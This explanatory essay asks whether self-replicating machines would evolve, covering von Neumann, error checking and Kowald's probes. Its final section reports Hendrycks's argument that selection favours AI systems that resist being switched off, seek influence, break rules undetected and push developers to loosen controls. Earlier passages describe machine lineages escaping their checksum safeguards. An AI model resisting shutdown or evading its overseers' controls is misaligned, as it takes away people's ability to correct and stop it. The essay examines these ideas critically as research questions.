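# Random variation and directed design in populations of self-replicating machines

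## Self-replicating machines and the part variation plays in evolution

A self-replicating machine is a machine or program that makes working copies of itself, which can make further copies in turn. Living things also reproduce, and they evolve. Over many generations their descendants come to differ from them, and some lines become far more complex than their ancestors. Whether self-replicating machines would evolve too is an old question. Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, trace it to the 1860s, when the novelist Samuel Butler and the economist Alfred Marshall took it up within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The mathematician John von Neumann developed the first rigorous theory of such machines in the late 1940s.

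Suppose engineers land a factory on an asteroid. The factory digs ore, smelts it and builds a second factory from a plan in its memory. It also copies the plan for the second factory, compares the copy with the original symbol by symbol, and discards any copy that differs. Each new factory does the same, so after thirty rounds of doubling there are about a billion identical factories. A bacterium in a flask of broth also doubles, but it copies its DNA with occasional errors, so its billion descendants are not all alike. If an antibiotic is added, most of them die, but a few may happen to carry an error that protects them, and their descendants refill the flask. The factories have no such variation, so a fault in the plan that stops one of them stops them all. Exact copying also keeps them from drifting away from what the engineers intended.

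Writers on self-replicating machines disagree about whether real ones would stay like the factory or become like the bacterium. They also disagree about whether engineers could do without the bacterium's errors by revising the plan themselves as needed. Both questions depend on how a machine copies itself and on which changes to it its offspring inherit.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

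In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. A machine that builds another must contain both a complete description of its product and the equipment to carry out that description. It should therefore be more complicated than anything it builds, and each generation should be simpler than the last. Yet organisms do not get simpler in this way. He answered that the decline holds only for simple machines, and that above some minimum level of complication a machine can build its equal or something more complicated than itself. In lectures from 1949, which Arthur Burks edited for *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann guessed that this minimum lay in the millions of elementary parts.

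To show that such a machine is possible, he imagined one floating among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of parts, including girders, "muscles" that contract, organs that weld or cut, and simple switching elements. The machine consists of three devices and a description.

- The constructor, A, takes a description of any machine X, gathers the parts and builds X.
- The copier, B, takes a description and duplicates it mark by mark, whatever it describes.
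- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.
- The description, φ(A + B + C), is a chain of parts that works like a punched tape. It holds the instructions for building the three devices.

In the 1949 version, the controller first starts the copier, which duplicates the description. The controller then starts the constructor, which uses up one of the two descriptions as it builds a new A + B + C. Finally, the controller attaches the remaining description to the new machine and releases the pair. The machine (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) has produced another (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). Burks points out that the parent now lacks a description, and that a third copy would fix this.

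The scheme works because the machine uses the description twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it as a string of marks. Without the second use, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's description covers only the three devices, and the offspring gets its own description from the copier. In the chapter *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin single out this double use as the fundamental feature of the design.

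Cells do something very similar. In university lecture notes, Rocha compares the copying to the replication of DNA and the reading to the making of proteins, and notes that von Neumann proposed his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. Von Neumann himself explained in a letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg that the part being copied and read was a description of the machine rather than a duplicate of it, and that it played roughly the role that genetic material plays in an organism.

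In a manuscript he began in 1952, von Neumann considered having the copier scan the machine directly instead of using a description. To copy a working machine this way, the copier has to probe each part and watch the reaction, but the probing may set other parts going and so change the original during the examination. A static description avoids this problem. Von Neumann also thought that a machine that examined itself to obtain its own description would probably run into logical paradoxes. This was too pessimistic, at least for simple cases. In the 1970s Richard Laing showed, in an automaton model that Taylor and Dorin describe in the chapter *More Recent Developments*, that a machine can reproduce by inspecting itself.

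### Which changes reach the offspring

Suppose that a rock bends the crane on the first asteroid factory. The factory builds its offspring from a plan that specifies a straight crane, so the offspring gets a straight one. Now suppose that a cosmic ray instead alters the digit in the plan that sets the crane's length. The parent's crane doesn't change, but the next factory has a longer or shorter one, and so do all its descendants, because each receives a copy of the altered plan. Descendants therefore inherit the effects of damage only if the damage changes the plan. This is true even when the damaged part is the copier. A damaged copier may garble the plan it hands on, and descendants then inherit the garbled plan, but the offspring's own copier is sound unless the garbling falls in the passage that specifies it.

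In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann added a fourth device, D, which has no part in reproduction (in the factory, it might be a workshop that makes solar panels for the owners). He defined a mutation as a "random change of one element anywhere". A change in the body of the constructor, copier or controller usually stops the machine from reproducing properly. If the change is in the part of the description that specifies those three devices, the parent still produces offspring, but they are sterile. If it is in the part that specifies D, the offspring carry an altered device, D′, reproduce as well as before, and pass D′ on. So most random changes are lethal, but a few are harmless enough to last.

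He did not regard this as a defect. Growing crystals also make more of themselves, but nobody wants to count them as self-reproducing, so he suggested that true self-reproduction should include the ability to undergo heritable mutation.

The separation of body and description is a feature of von Neumann's design. Laing's self-inspecting automata have no such barrier, because a machine that copies itself by examining its present state can pass on what has happened to it during its life. Von Neumann wrote in the 1952 manuscript that his own scheme could achieve something similar. He saw no difficulty in adding devices that would rewrite the machine's description in response to outside stimuli, so that experience would alter heredity. He thought this was a step in the right direction but needed much more analysis. He also noted that his machines would collide as they spread and compete for space,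 which might allow natural selection to operate among them, under conditions that "may be quite complicated ones".

Von Neumann showed how a machine could have heritable mutations, but he did not get much further. The last of the five questions in his manuscript is whether machines that build machines can progress from simpler types to more complicated ones, and from less efficient to more efficient. He proposed to prove that self-reproduction was possible, but left efficiency aside because nobody had defined it well enough. His design also does not address fuel or repair, as Taylor and Dorin observe. The only version he worked out in detail runs on a grid of cells, each of which can take 29 states, and one machine with its description would fill roughly 200,000 cells. The first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared in 1995. To determine whether a population of such machines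 would evolve, we need an account of what evolution requires.

### Lewontin's three conditions

The best-known account is by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction).
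3. Offspring resemble their parents in the characteristics that affect those rates (heredity).

A population evolves as long as the three conditions hold. Lewontin stressed how little they require. They do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so inheritance can be genetic or cultural. They also do not require scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

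The individuals don't have to be alive, either. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put an RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the miscopied molecules multiplied faster than the original. One variant resisted a chemical that slows the copying. Without the chemical, both the variant and the original doubled every minute. With it, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, the original would increase about 1,000-fold in 41 minutes and the variant about 1.5 million-fold.

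Those figures also illustrate fitness in the biological sense, the expected number of copies that a variant leaves. Fitness depends on the surroundings. The resistant RNA, for example, had no advantage in a clean tube. Fitness also has nothing to do with value to humans. An asteroid factory would become fitter if it stopped making solar panels for its owners and used the metal to build another factory.

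Godfrey-Smith (2007) refines these conditions in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. He argues that fitness need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects reproductive success. He also shows that the number of offspring can be a misleading measure of fitness. Suppose one type splits in two every day and another every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, but after ten days a founder of the faster type has 1,024 descendants and a founder of the slower type has 32. This second point probably matters more for self-replicating machines, because a design that copies itself sooner can take over without making more copies per machine.

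The identical factories on the asteroid meet only some of Lewontin's conditions. They reproduce, and they resemble their parents perfectly, but they do not differ from one another, so selection cannot change the population as it grows. If a second design that builds its successor in half the time lands beside the first, selection begins at once. It ends fairly soon, when the faster design has all the ore and the population is uniform again. Selection between two designs can never produce a third, so evolution continues only if something keeps supplying new heritable variants, at least some of which are improvements. A lineage's capacity to supply such variants is its evolvability.

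### Random variation, directed variation and selection

Lewontin's conditions do not specify the source of variation, which can be copying errors or changes that an engineer makes to the plan. Some formulations add that variation must be random, but Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement. He says natural selection can still occur when variation is biased towards what is useful, although it may then explain less of the result.

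Random variation here means heritable change that is no more likely to occur because it would be useful. Some parts of a machine's description may be much more prone to error than others, but the errors are still random if usefulness has no influence on where or when they occur. How closely mutation in living things fits this definition is a matter for experiment. Directed variation is heritable change that a designer, human or machine, proposes because the designer expects it to help, even if that expectation is wrong. Von Neumann's devices for rewriting heredity from experience would produce directed variation if their rules favoured changes that were expected to help. Otherwise, the variation they produced would be random.

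Selection, the process by which some variants leave more copies than others because of their traits, is distinct from both random variation and directed design. Either kind of variation can occur with or without human control over selection, though people often assume that random variation always goes with the struggle for existence and design with human control. A pigeon breeder relies on unplanned mutations but chooses which birds mate. Hospital bacteria also vary at random, but the drugs on the ward select the resistant ones, which nobody working there wants. Engineers who draft three revised factory plans, test them and keep the best direct both the variation and the selection. If they instead release all three versions on the asteroid and leave them alone, the version that copies itself fastest will take over, whether or not the engineers would have chosen it.

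Godfrey-Smith treats natural and artificial selection alike because the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology. Anyone worried about rivalry between machines and people has more reason to keep the distinction, because a breeder can refuse to copy a dangerous variant.

### Three kinds of replicator

Taylor and Dorin also sort self-replicating machines by what their builders want from them. The term standard-replicator implies only that a machine makes a faithful copy of itself. An evo-replicator can also pass on heritable variations, so that natural selection can make its descendants better adapted or more complex. A maker-replicator manufactures other things besides its own copies. Its appeal is economic, because the owner pays for one machine, which multiplies on site and then produces fresh water, solar collectors or refined ore at a rate that grows with the number of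 machines.

Researchers who work on evo-replicators want their machines to acquire abilities that nobody gave them. Those who work on maker-replicators usually see this as a danger and look for safeguards against it. The split roughly follows the divide between software and hardware. According to Taylor and Dorin's opening chapter, *Self-Reproducing Machines*, most evo-replicators are programs, and several such systems already run; most physical projects aim at maker-replicators and had not gone beyond concepts and prototypes when the book appeared in 2020.

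Von Neumann's automaton belongs to two of these categories. With the device D attached it is a maker-replicator, and since its description can mutate and still work, it is also an evo-replicator. Taylor and Dorin call the combination an evo-maker-replicator. Von Neumann wanted both abilities, but writers disagree about machines whose builders want only the manufacturing, and they have taken three main positions. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, follow the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler in holding that a machine can replicate without being able to evolve, and that building one that could evolve would be a separate and difficult task. Others reply that in any large enough population of copying machines, some heritable differences will arise that affect the rate of copying, and selection will act on them whatever the designers intended. The third view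 is that design replaces mutation, because people or the machines themselves can deliberately write better descriptions instead of waiting for errors to produce them.

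## The case that engineered replicators will not evolve

Drexler, Freitas and Merkle accept that selection acts on any population whose members differ in heritable ways that affect reproduction. They deny that machines must form such a population merely because they copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle borrow a distinction from the biologist John Maynard Smith. Replicators that multiply and breed true, like the identical asteroid factories, are only "units of selection". They would be "units of evolution" if their heredity were inexact. Freitas and Merkle want engineers to remove the inexactness for safety, because they expect that evolvable hardware, left unchecked, would develop capabilities faster than centrally planned machinery.

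The claim is therefore about what careful designers can achieve, and a careless designer could still build a machine that evolves. The claim rests on two arguments. The first is that a random error in a designed machine nearly always breaks the machine instead of improving it. The second is that a machine can check a copied description before building from it.

### Brittle designs

Drexler set out the argument about breakage in a 1989 paper, *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems*. In a short preface reprinted on the website Futurismic, he writes that a lineage evolves through small, uncoordinated changes, and that the organism must still work and compete after each one. This requirement has shaped how organisms are organised and how they develop. Engineers do not face this requirement. They can change a hundred parts in one revision, and an intermediate version is useful to them as an idea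 even if it would never run.

Drexler distinguishes O-style (organic) systems from M-style (mechanical) ones, according to *organic vs machine evolution*, a comment on the paper by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation he co-founded. If a mutation lengthens an animal's leg bone, the muscles, skin and blood vessels grow to fit it, so one change can produce a working longer leg. A machine made of separately specified parts does not adjust itself in this way. An engineer who widens a quarter-inch pipe to half an inch must also change the fittings, valves and supports, because any one of these changes alone leaves parts that don't fit. If the job takes ten specific changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in a given copy, all ten will occur together in about one copy in 10⁶⁰.

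Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whom Freitas and Merkle quote at length, explains the difference using design space, the set of all possible designs. Two designs are neighbours if a single likely error turns one into the other. Every organism reached its present design through a chain of neighbours that all worked, so it probably still has working neighbours. An engineer reaches a design by reasoning and can skip large regions where nothing works. The resulting design may be isolated, so that no single error can improve it.

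Artificial machines are not necessarily brittle. Freitas and Merkle note that engineers who use an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a design through many small random changes, get a machine with the same kind of history as an organism. Those engineers should expect the machine to tolerate errors, as organisms do. Yudkowsky also asks whether anyone has audited a given replicator against the mutations it is likely to undergo. Without such an audit, we can only guess that the design is brittle.

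Engineers can make a design more brittle on purpose. Von Neumann preferred to describe a machine with a recipe, which lists the steps of construction, rather than a blueprint, which lists the parts and their places. An error in an early step of a recipe can change the whole machine, while an error in a late step may only adjust a detail. Random errors then produce changes of many sizes, which gives selection more variation to act on. Freitas and Merkle therefore favour a blueprint. They would also replace von Neumann's universal constructor with a simpler one that can still build a copy of itself. Their other precautions remove features that help organisms evolve. Unlike sexual organisms and bacteria, the machines would not exchange passages of their descriptions, and the descriptions would have a fixed length so that no error could add a new passage.

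However, a machine with brittle hardware can still have a description that tolerates change. As the Foresight Institute comment points out, evolution takes place in the genome, so working designs need to be close together only there. In a highly compressed description, one number might set the diameter of the pipe, and the machine might work out the fittings, valves and supports from it. A single error would then make all ten changes. This is a strong objection because engineers like to write plans this way to make them easy to revise.

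Encryption could restore the brittleness if the factory stored its plan in encrypted form and decrypted it just before building. A common type of cipher works on blocks of 128 bits, and one wrong bit in a stored block makes about 64 bits of the decrypted block wrong, in unpredictable places. The diameter of the pipe becomes nonsense, along with whatever else the block contains. A stream cipher would give no protection, because it turns one wrong bit in the stored plan into one wrong bit in the decrypted plan. Encryption also does nothing about errors that occur after decryption, while the plan is in working memory.

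Another weakness, which encryption only partly covers, is that random errors can easily disable parts, and a replicator may benefit from losing one. For example, an error that disables the asteroid factory's solar-panel workshop frees metal for more factories without requiring any other change. Engineers could make the factory depend on its own panels for power, so that it could not reproduce without the workshop, but they would have to foresee every such case.

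### The arithmetic of checked copying

The argument about checking is easier to quantify. A checksum is a short number computed from the whole description, and almost any change to the description changes it. The machine copies the description, computes the checksum of the copy and compares it with the correct value. Freitas and Merkle propose using the checksum as an activation key. If it is wrong, construction stops, or the system marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

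Take a description of 10¹⁰ bits, a little over a gigabyte, and a copier that gets one bit in 10¹⁵ wrong.

- Each copying produces 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁵ = 10⁻⁵ errors on average, so about one copy in 100,000 is damaged.
- A 256-bit checksum has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A damaged copy has the right one by chance with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.
- An undetected damaged copy therefore arises in about 10⁻⁸² of all copyings.
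- A single machine whose line doubles 66 times gives rise to nearly 10²⁰ copyings. The expected number of undetected mutants among them is 10²⁰ × 10⁻⁸² = 10⁻⁶².

The price of this protection is low, since the machines throw away only one copy in 100,000.

The example assumes a very accurate copier. Freitas and Merkle give 10⁻¹⁵ as the error rate per manufacturing operation anticipated for mature assemblers, machines that build products molecule by molecule. Drexler's minimal assembler of 1992 could have a rate as high as 10⁻⁸. If a copier got one bit in 10⁸ wrong, each copy would contain about 100 errors. The checksum would reject almost all the copies, and the line would end.

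A checksum only detects errors, so the machine needs redundancy to correct them. It could make three copies of the description and set each bit to the value that most copies share. With an error rate of 10⁻⁸, the chance that a given bit is wrong in at least two of the three is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Only about three corrected descriptions in a million would then contain any error, and the checksum could reject those.

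Living cells copy much less accurately. The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes roughly one lasting error in every 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ letters of DNA it copies. Its genome has about 4.6 million letters, so between one daughter cell in 200 and one in 2,000 carries a new mutation. A human child carries dozens of new mutations. Cells have enzymes that proofread and repair DNA, but once both strands carry an altered letter, the cell has no master copy to compare it with.

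The case depends heavily on checking. With the same numbers but no checksum, 10²⁰ copyings would produce 10¹⁵ damaged descriptions. Brittleness alone would then keep viable mutants out only if fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ left a machine able to reproduce, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a complicated machine. Some self-copying programs tolerate many random changes, though their programmers wanted them to. But a billion asteroid factories without a checksum would produce only about 10,000 damaged descriptions, and brittleness might be enough for a population of that size.

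### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for heredity to work at all. Suppose that the best description in a population leaves σ times as many copies as its mutants do on average. It has L symbols, and the copier gets each symbol wrong with probability u. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e⁻ᵘᴸ when u is small. The best description holds its place only if its perfect copies alone outnumber the mutants' offspring, that is, if σe⁻ᵘᴸ is greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives the longest description that selection can sustain:

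L < ln σ / u

Above this length, errors build up faster than selection removes them, and the best description disappears among its own mutants.

If the best description has a twofold advantage, ln σ is about 0.7. Some RNA viruses miscopy about one letter in 10⁴, which gives a limit of 7,000 letters, and many of them have genomes of around 10,000 letters, close to that limit. For *E. coli*, an error rate of 10⁻⁹ gives a limit of 700 million letters, about 150 times the length of its genome. The factory's limit is 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 70,000 times the length of its plan.

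A population with an error rate far below Eigen's limit of about 0.7 errors per copy has reliable heredity, but it can still evolve, as *E. coli* does. Drexler's case requires much greater accuracy. To expect no undetected mutants in 10²⁰ copyings, designers must keep undetected damage below one copy in 10²⁰. Between these two rates, a population has both working heredity and a supply of variants. If the checksum works as the calculation assumes, it keeps the factories' rate of undetected damage far below this range.

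An occasional mutant would not be enough for continuing evolution. Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that people should treat evolution quantitatively. According to a later summary of the post, he relies on Price's equation, in which the change in a trait's average each generation equals the covariance between the trait and fitness. The covariance is zero when all the factories have the same plan, and it returns to zero once a faster mutant has replaced the rest. Large cumulative change requires accurate inheritance and new variation over many generations. A single undetected mutant supplies neither unless its mutation has damaged the check itself.

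### What happens if the check fails

The figure of 10⁻⁶² assumes that the machinery computing the checksum is sound, that it runs at every copying, and that a wrong result always stops construction. If the check instead failed once in a trillion copyings and let anything through when it did, about 1,000 of the 10¹⁵ damaged descriptions would get past it. To expect fewer than one, engineers would need a check that fails less than once in 10¹⁵ copyings, which a longer checksum would not provide.

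A second check, in which each new machine verifies its own description before it starts work, could make undetected mutants much rarer. If each check fails once in a trillion times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10²⁴ times, and the expected number of undetected mutants falls to 10⁻⁹. The failures may not be independent, however, because two checkers that follow the same plan share any flaw in it, and one burst of radiation may disable both.

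Most of the mutants that got through would be broken. The more worrying kind is a mutant whose description no longer specifies a working check. It makes damaged copies at the full rate of one in 100,000 and builds machines from them, so its descendants keep varying. It may also reproduce faster, because it spends no time or material on checking. If checking takes 1% of the time needed to make a copy, a lineage that skips it could grow from one machine in a billion to half the population in two or three thousand generations, assuming that machines wear out and others take their place.

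Designers can make this escape harder by combining the check with encryption. If the machine can decrypt its plan only with a key that it computes from the correct stored plan, a machine that skips the computation cannot build a copy. A lineage could still escape by storing its plan unencrypted, but that would take several coordinated changes, which random errors rarely produce. Neither measure is sufficient alone, because each leaves a gap that the other covers.

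### Instructions from outside

A more drastic measure is to keep the description out of the machine altogether. In the broadcast architecture that Freitas and Merkle describe, acoustic, electrical or chemical signals from outside drive the robot arm step by step, and the same channel can supply power. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had already suggested in 1967 that a self-reproducing system could get its control information from its surroundings. According to *More Recent Developments*, he conceded that people might then question how far the system replicated itself.

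Broadcasting prevents evolution because each machine gets its instructions from a transmitter instead of inheriting them from its parent. A machine that receives a garbled signal may build a faulty copy, but that copy gets its own instructions from the transmitter. Kurzweil adds in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* that operators could halt runaway replication by shutting off the source. But every machine depends on one transmitter, so an error there reaches all of them at once. Broadcasting suits assemblers in a tank much better than probes in other solar systems, which would have to wait years for a signal.

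Drexler later pointed out, as Kurzweil reports, that a nanoscale assembler need not replicate itself. Freitas and Merkle describe his 1992 design for a factory that would turn small molecules into a product weighing about a kilogram in roughly an hour. In ten stages, progressively larger machines would assemble progressively larger components. The machines in such a factory do not make others of their own kind, so an altered machine leaves no descendants, however well it works.

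### Errors that bypass the description

Neither a checksum nor a transmitter stops an error that leaves the description unchanged. A factory with a bent crane can build sound offspring only if the bent crane can build a straight one. Freitas and Merkle quote the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix, who notes that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Yudkowsky compares such a defect to a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold without any change in the DNA. Selection can act on these defects because they are heritable. They probably could not support much evolution, since few are likely to reproduce themselves so exactly, whereas a 10¹⁰-bit description can vary in an enormous number of ways.

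Physical errors may be more likely to end a lineage than to improve it. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, uses this possibility to explain why nobody has found alien machines in the solar system. The physicist Frank Tipler argued around 1980 that an intelligent species that wanted to explore other stars would fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes, and that their absence shows there are no such species. Kowald replies that the probes may break down before they reach us, even if the data in their computers never changes.

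He takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, are partly made of proteins, so inaccurate ribosomes build the next generation of ribosomes inaccurately. The chemist Leslie Orgel pointed out in 1963 that such errors might compound. Later models showed that if accuracy is below a threshold, each generation is worse than the last until protein-making collapses. Above the threshold, the error rate settles at a stable level, as it normally does in living cells. This threshold applies to errors in the equipment that carries out the description, whereas Eigen's applies to errors in copying the description.

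Engineers can tolerate imperfect tools as long as each generation passes on less than all of the error it inherited. Suppose that each generation of tools has a fresh error of 0.1% plus half of its parents' error. The error rises towards 0.2% and levels off. If each generation instead has the same fresh error plus 1.2 times its parents' error, the error grows by at least a fifth in every generation until the tools break down.

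Kowald models the bad case, in which each generation of probes works 5% less well than the last and replication stops when performance falls to 10% of the original. The probes travel at 1% of the speed of light between stars five light years apart, and the first generation needs 500 years to make a copy. Replication slows as performance falls, so the probes cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years but need another 114,000 for the next 100. They stop after 45 generations, about 225 light years from home. Faultless probes would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

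The model assumes a fixed loss in every generation, so it illustrates a collapse but gives no evidence that one would occur. Kowald concedes that engineers could build a probe above the threshold but argues that they would have no reason to. Greater accuracy means more rejected parts, more quality checks and a larger probe, all of which slow replication. Builders who live for a few thousand years at most would prefer quick results nearby to a report from a star 200 light years away, which even faultless probes would need 40,000 years to reach. This part of the argument is weaker than the biology. His curve relating accuracy to replication time is a sketch that is not based on data, and if extra accuracy slows replication only slightly, even a mild interest in distant stars would be a reason to build more accurate probes.

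Kowald's model also assumes that all probes in a generation are equally worn. In practice, some would be in better condition than others. If those probes built better offspring, they would leave more descendants, and selection would slow the decline. A checksum could not prevent this kind of evolution, so the omission matters for Drexler's case as well as Kowald's.

Physical errors need a physical remedy. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026) distinguishes informational fidelity, which covers software and design files, from manufacturing fidelity, and stresses that a replicator must manufacture its own quality control. Unlike a bit, a gauge can be slightly off, and a machine with a faulty gauge may pass a faulty gauge on to its offspring. Engineers could stop this inheritance of errors by calibrating the gauges against something that no earlier machine made, such as the wavelength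 of light from a particular kind of atom.

Building machines atom by atom, as Drexler proposed, would make manufacturing errors more like digital ones, because an atom is either in its specified place or not. By Freitas and Merkle's figures, Drexler's minimal assembler has about 20 million atoms. If each atom takes one operation, an error rate of 10⁻⁸ leaves a fault in nearly one assembler in five, and a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ leaves a fault in one in 50 million. Kowald's worry therefore applies most strongly to machines that cut, screw and weld, which are also the ones engineers know how to build.

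### How long a description can last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are much more optimistic than Kowald about preserving information. They ask whether institutions run by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do all the work such an institution needs, could pursue fixed goals for millions of years or longer. They argue, in part, that digital error correction would make accidental changes to the stored goals extremely unlikely, even over billions of years. Keeping copies in many places would protect the goals against local accidents, so only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy every copy.

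The arithmetic supports the claim that engineered replicators will not evolve. If each stored bit has a 10⁻¹² chance of flipping in a year, a single copy of a 10¹⁰-bit description would collect about ten million errors in a billion years. If a machine instead keeps three copies, compares them once a year and corrects any bit that disagrees with the other two, an error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies within one year. The probability of this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ per year for any given bit, so the expected number of surviving errors in the whole description over a billion years is about 0.00003.

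This conclusion is compatible with Kowald's, which concerns machinery rather than information. Machinery must still carry out the yearly comparison and replace worn-out storage for a billion years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also accept that perfect storage does not determine how a system will behave. An AI that keeps learning might start to act differently even if the record of its goals stays the same, and they discuss how an institution could watch for this. The same problem could arise in a factory that learns and passes on what it has learned, but not in one that only follows its plan. Freitas and Merkle count learning among the features that make a replicator less safe.

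None of the checks described so far stops deliberate changes to the plan. A checksum confirms that a copy matches an approved original, but not that the original is any good. When engineers revise the plan, they also issue a new checksum, and the machines accept both. Owners will often want to revise the plan to repair a fault or handle a new kind of ore. *More Recent Developments* notes that Tipler counted this as an advantage of self-replicating probes, since their makers could radio them the latest designs to keep them from becoming obsolete.

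If several owners send out different revisions, the population contains several designs, all with valid checksums, and selection can act among them. Forbidding revisions would prevent this, but it would also leave every machine with any flaws in the original plan. A compromise is for the machines to accept only revisions digitally signed with a secret key. This limits who can introduce new variants, but not which variants the key's holder, or a thief who steals it, can introduce.

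## The case that populations of copying machines will evolve whatever their designers intend

A checksum keeps accidental changes out of a machine's plan, but it lets through every change the owners approve. Samuel Butler thought deliberate changes were enough for machines to evolve. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, he traced the descent of machinery from the lever to the engines of a great steamship and concluded that machines would succeed humans as rulers of the earth. He hoped they would treat people kindly, since they would need human help to feed, repair and reproduce themselves.

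None of Butler's machines copies itself. He addressed this difficulty in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), through a treatise by a fictional scholar. The scholar points out that red clover cannot reproduce unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. Machines might likewise reproduce through people, and a varied group of machines might together produce one that resembles none of them. The scholar attributes selection among machines to competition between their owners, rather than to the direct struggle found among animals. A manufacturer who keeps an outdated loom loses business to a competitor who scraps his, so owners preserve the better designs without meaning to advance machines as a class.

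On this account, inventors supply the variation, drawings and patterns carry a design from one generation to the next, and customers select among the results. This kind of evolution does not depend on copying errors, so brittle designs and error-checked copying would not prevent it. The people of Erewhon stop it by destroying their newer machines. In the chapter *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin report that Butler doubted whether anything short of giving up technological development would give humans control. Among the early writers they review, only Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* introduced the word "robot", gave much thought to controlling how the machines reproduce.

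*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* takes the opposite view, that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention. This condition is too strict for evolution, since viruses evolve quickly even though they cannot replicate without the machinery of a cell. It is more plausible as a condition for displacing humans, because people could stop building machines that depend on human help. Butler would answer that a manufacturer who stops alone goes out of business.

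### Hendrycks's four premises

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies similar reasoning to artificial intelligence. His argument needs four premises:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ from one another.
2. New systems will resemble earlier ones.
3. Some systems will spread more than others.
4. Competition will reward systems that look after themselves, and will push developers to relax the controls that might prevent this.

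The argument's only premise about variation is that many systems will differ, whether or not the differences are accidental. Hendrycks expects companies, armies and individuals to adapt AI systems to their own purposes. He thinks a single system is unlikely to get so far ahead that it has no rivals.

Hendrycks's premise about resemblance concerns heredity, which he calls retention. Engineers copy a model, modify it, or train a new one on an old one's output. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before. Hendrycks adds that retention does not require reproduction, since Price's equation requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports him with simulations of populations that undergo selection although their members never reproduce.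 But the looser the definition of evolution, the less we can conclude from a population meeting it. For example, hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach, so selection makes the average pebble harder without any reproduction, but it never produces a new kind of pebble.

The other two premises concern selection. A system spreads when people adopt it, copy it or imitate it. Usefulness helps it spread, but Hendrycks argues that several less welcome traits do too. If an office runs two AI systems and the staff use one in everything they do, they will switch off the other one first. A system that seeks influence and resources may serve its owner better than one that does not. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has options that a law-abiding one lacks, and occasionally one of those options will benefit its owner.

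He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and its reasoning is much harder to follow. Large language models acquired abilities that their developers neither planned nor expected. Developers gave up transparency for performance at each step. This shows that they valued performance more, but it doesn't show that systems that resist control spread faster than systems that accept it.

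### From selection to selfishness

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will be selfish. He uses the word as biologists do, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. By this definition, an AI that takes over a clerk's job is often selfish, even though it may spread by doing exactly what its owner asks. Hendrycks also describes selfish systems as having no motivation to cooperate with humans, which is a much stronger claim and does not follow from the definition.

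Meeting Lewontin's conditions guarantees only that some selection takes place. The strength and direction of that selection each need separate evidence. The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that whether selection makes AI dangerous depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

Suppose that systems that are hard to switch off leave 1% more copies per generation than their rivals. If one system in a million starts with this trait, it takes about 1,400 generations to spread to half the population. If systems with the trait leave twice as many copies as their rivals, it takes 20. Hendrycks argues that AI generations could be very short, so that millions might pass in a human lifetime. This is plausible for a program that edits its own code or instructions. At one generation an hour, 1,400 generations take two months.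 But developers need months to train a large model, and at one generation a year the same change takes 1,400 years.

A trait spreads by selection only if the systems that have more of it leave more copies. Owners keep some old software because removing it would be too disruptive, as Hendrycks's example suggests. But they may also refuse to buy a product that they cannot stop. In the 1850s Elisha Otis demonstrated a brake that holds a lift if its rope breaks, and passenger lifts spread partly because customers trusted the brake. Lewontin's conditions don't determine which effect will be larger for AI.

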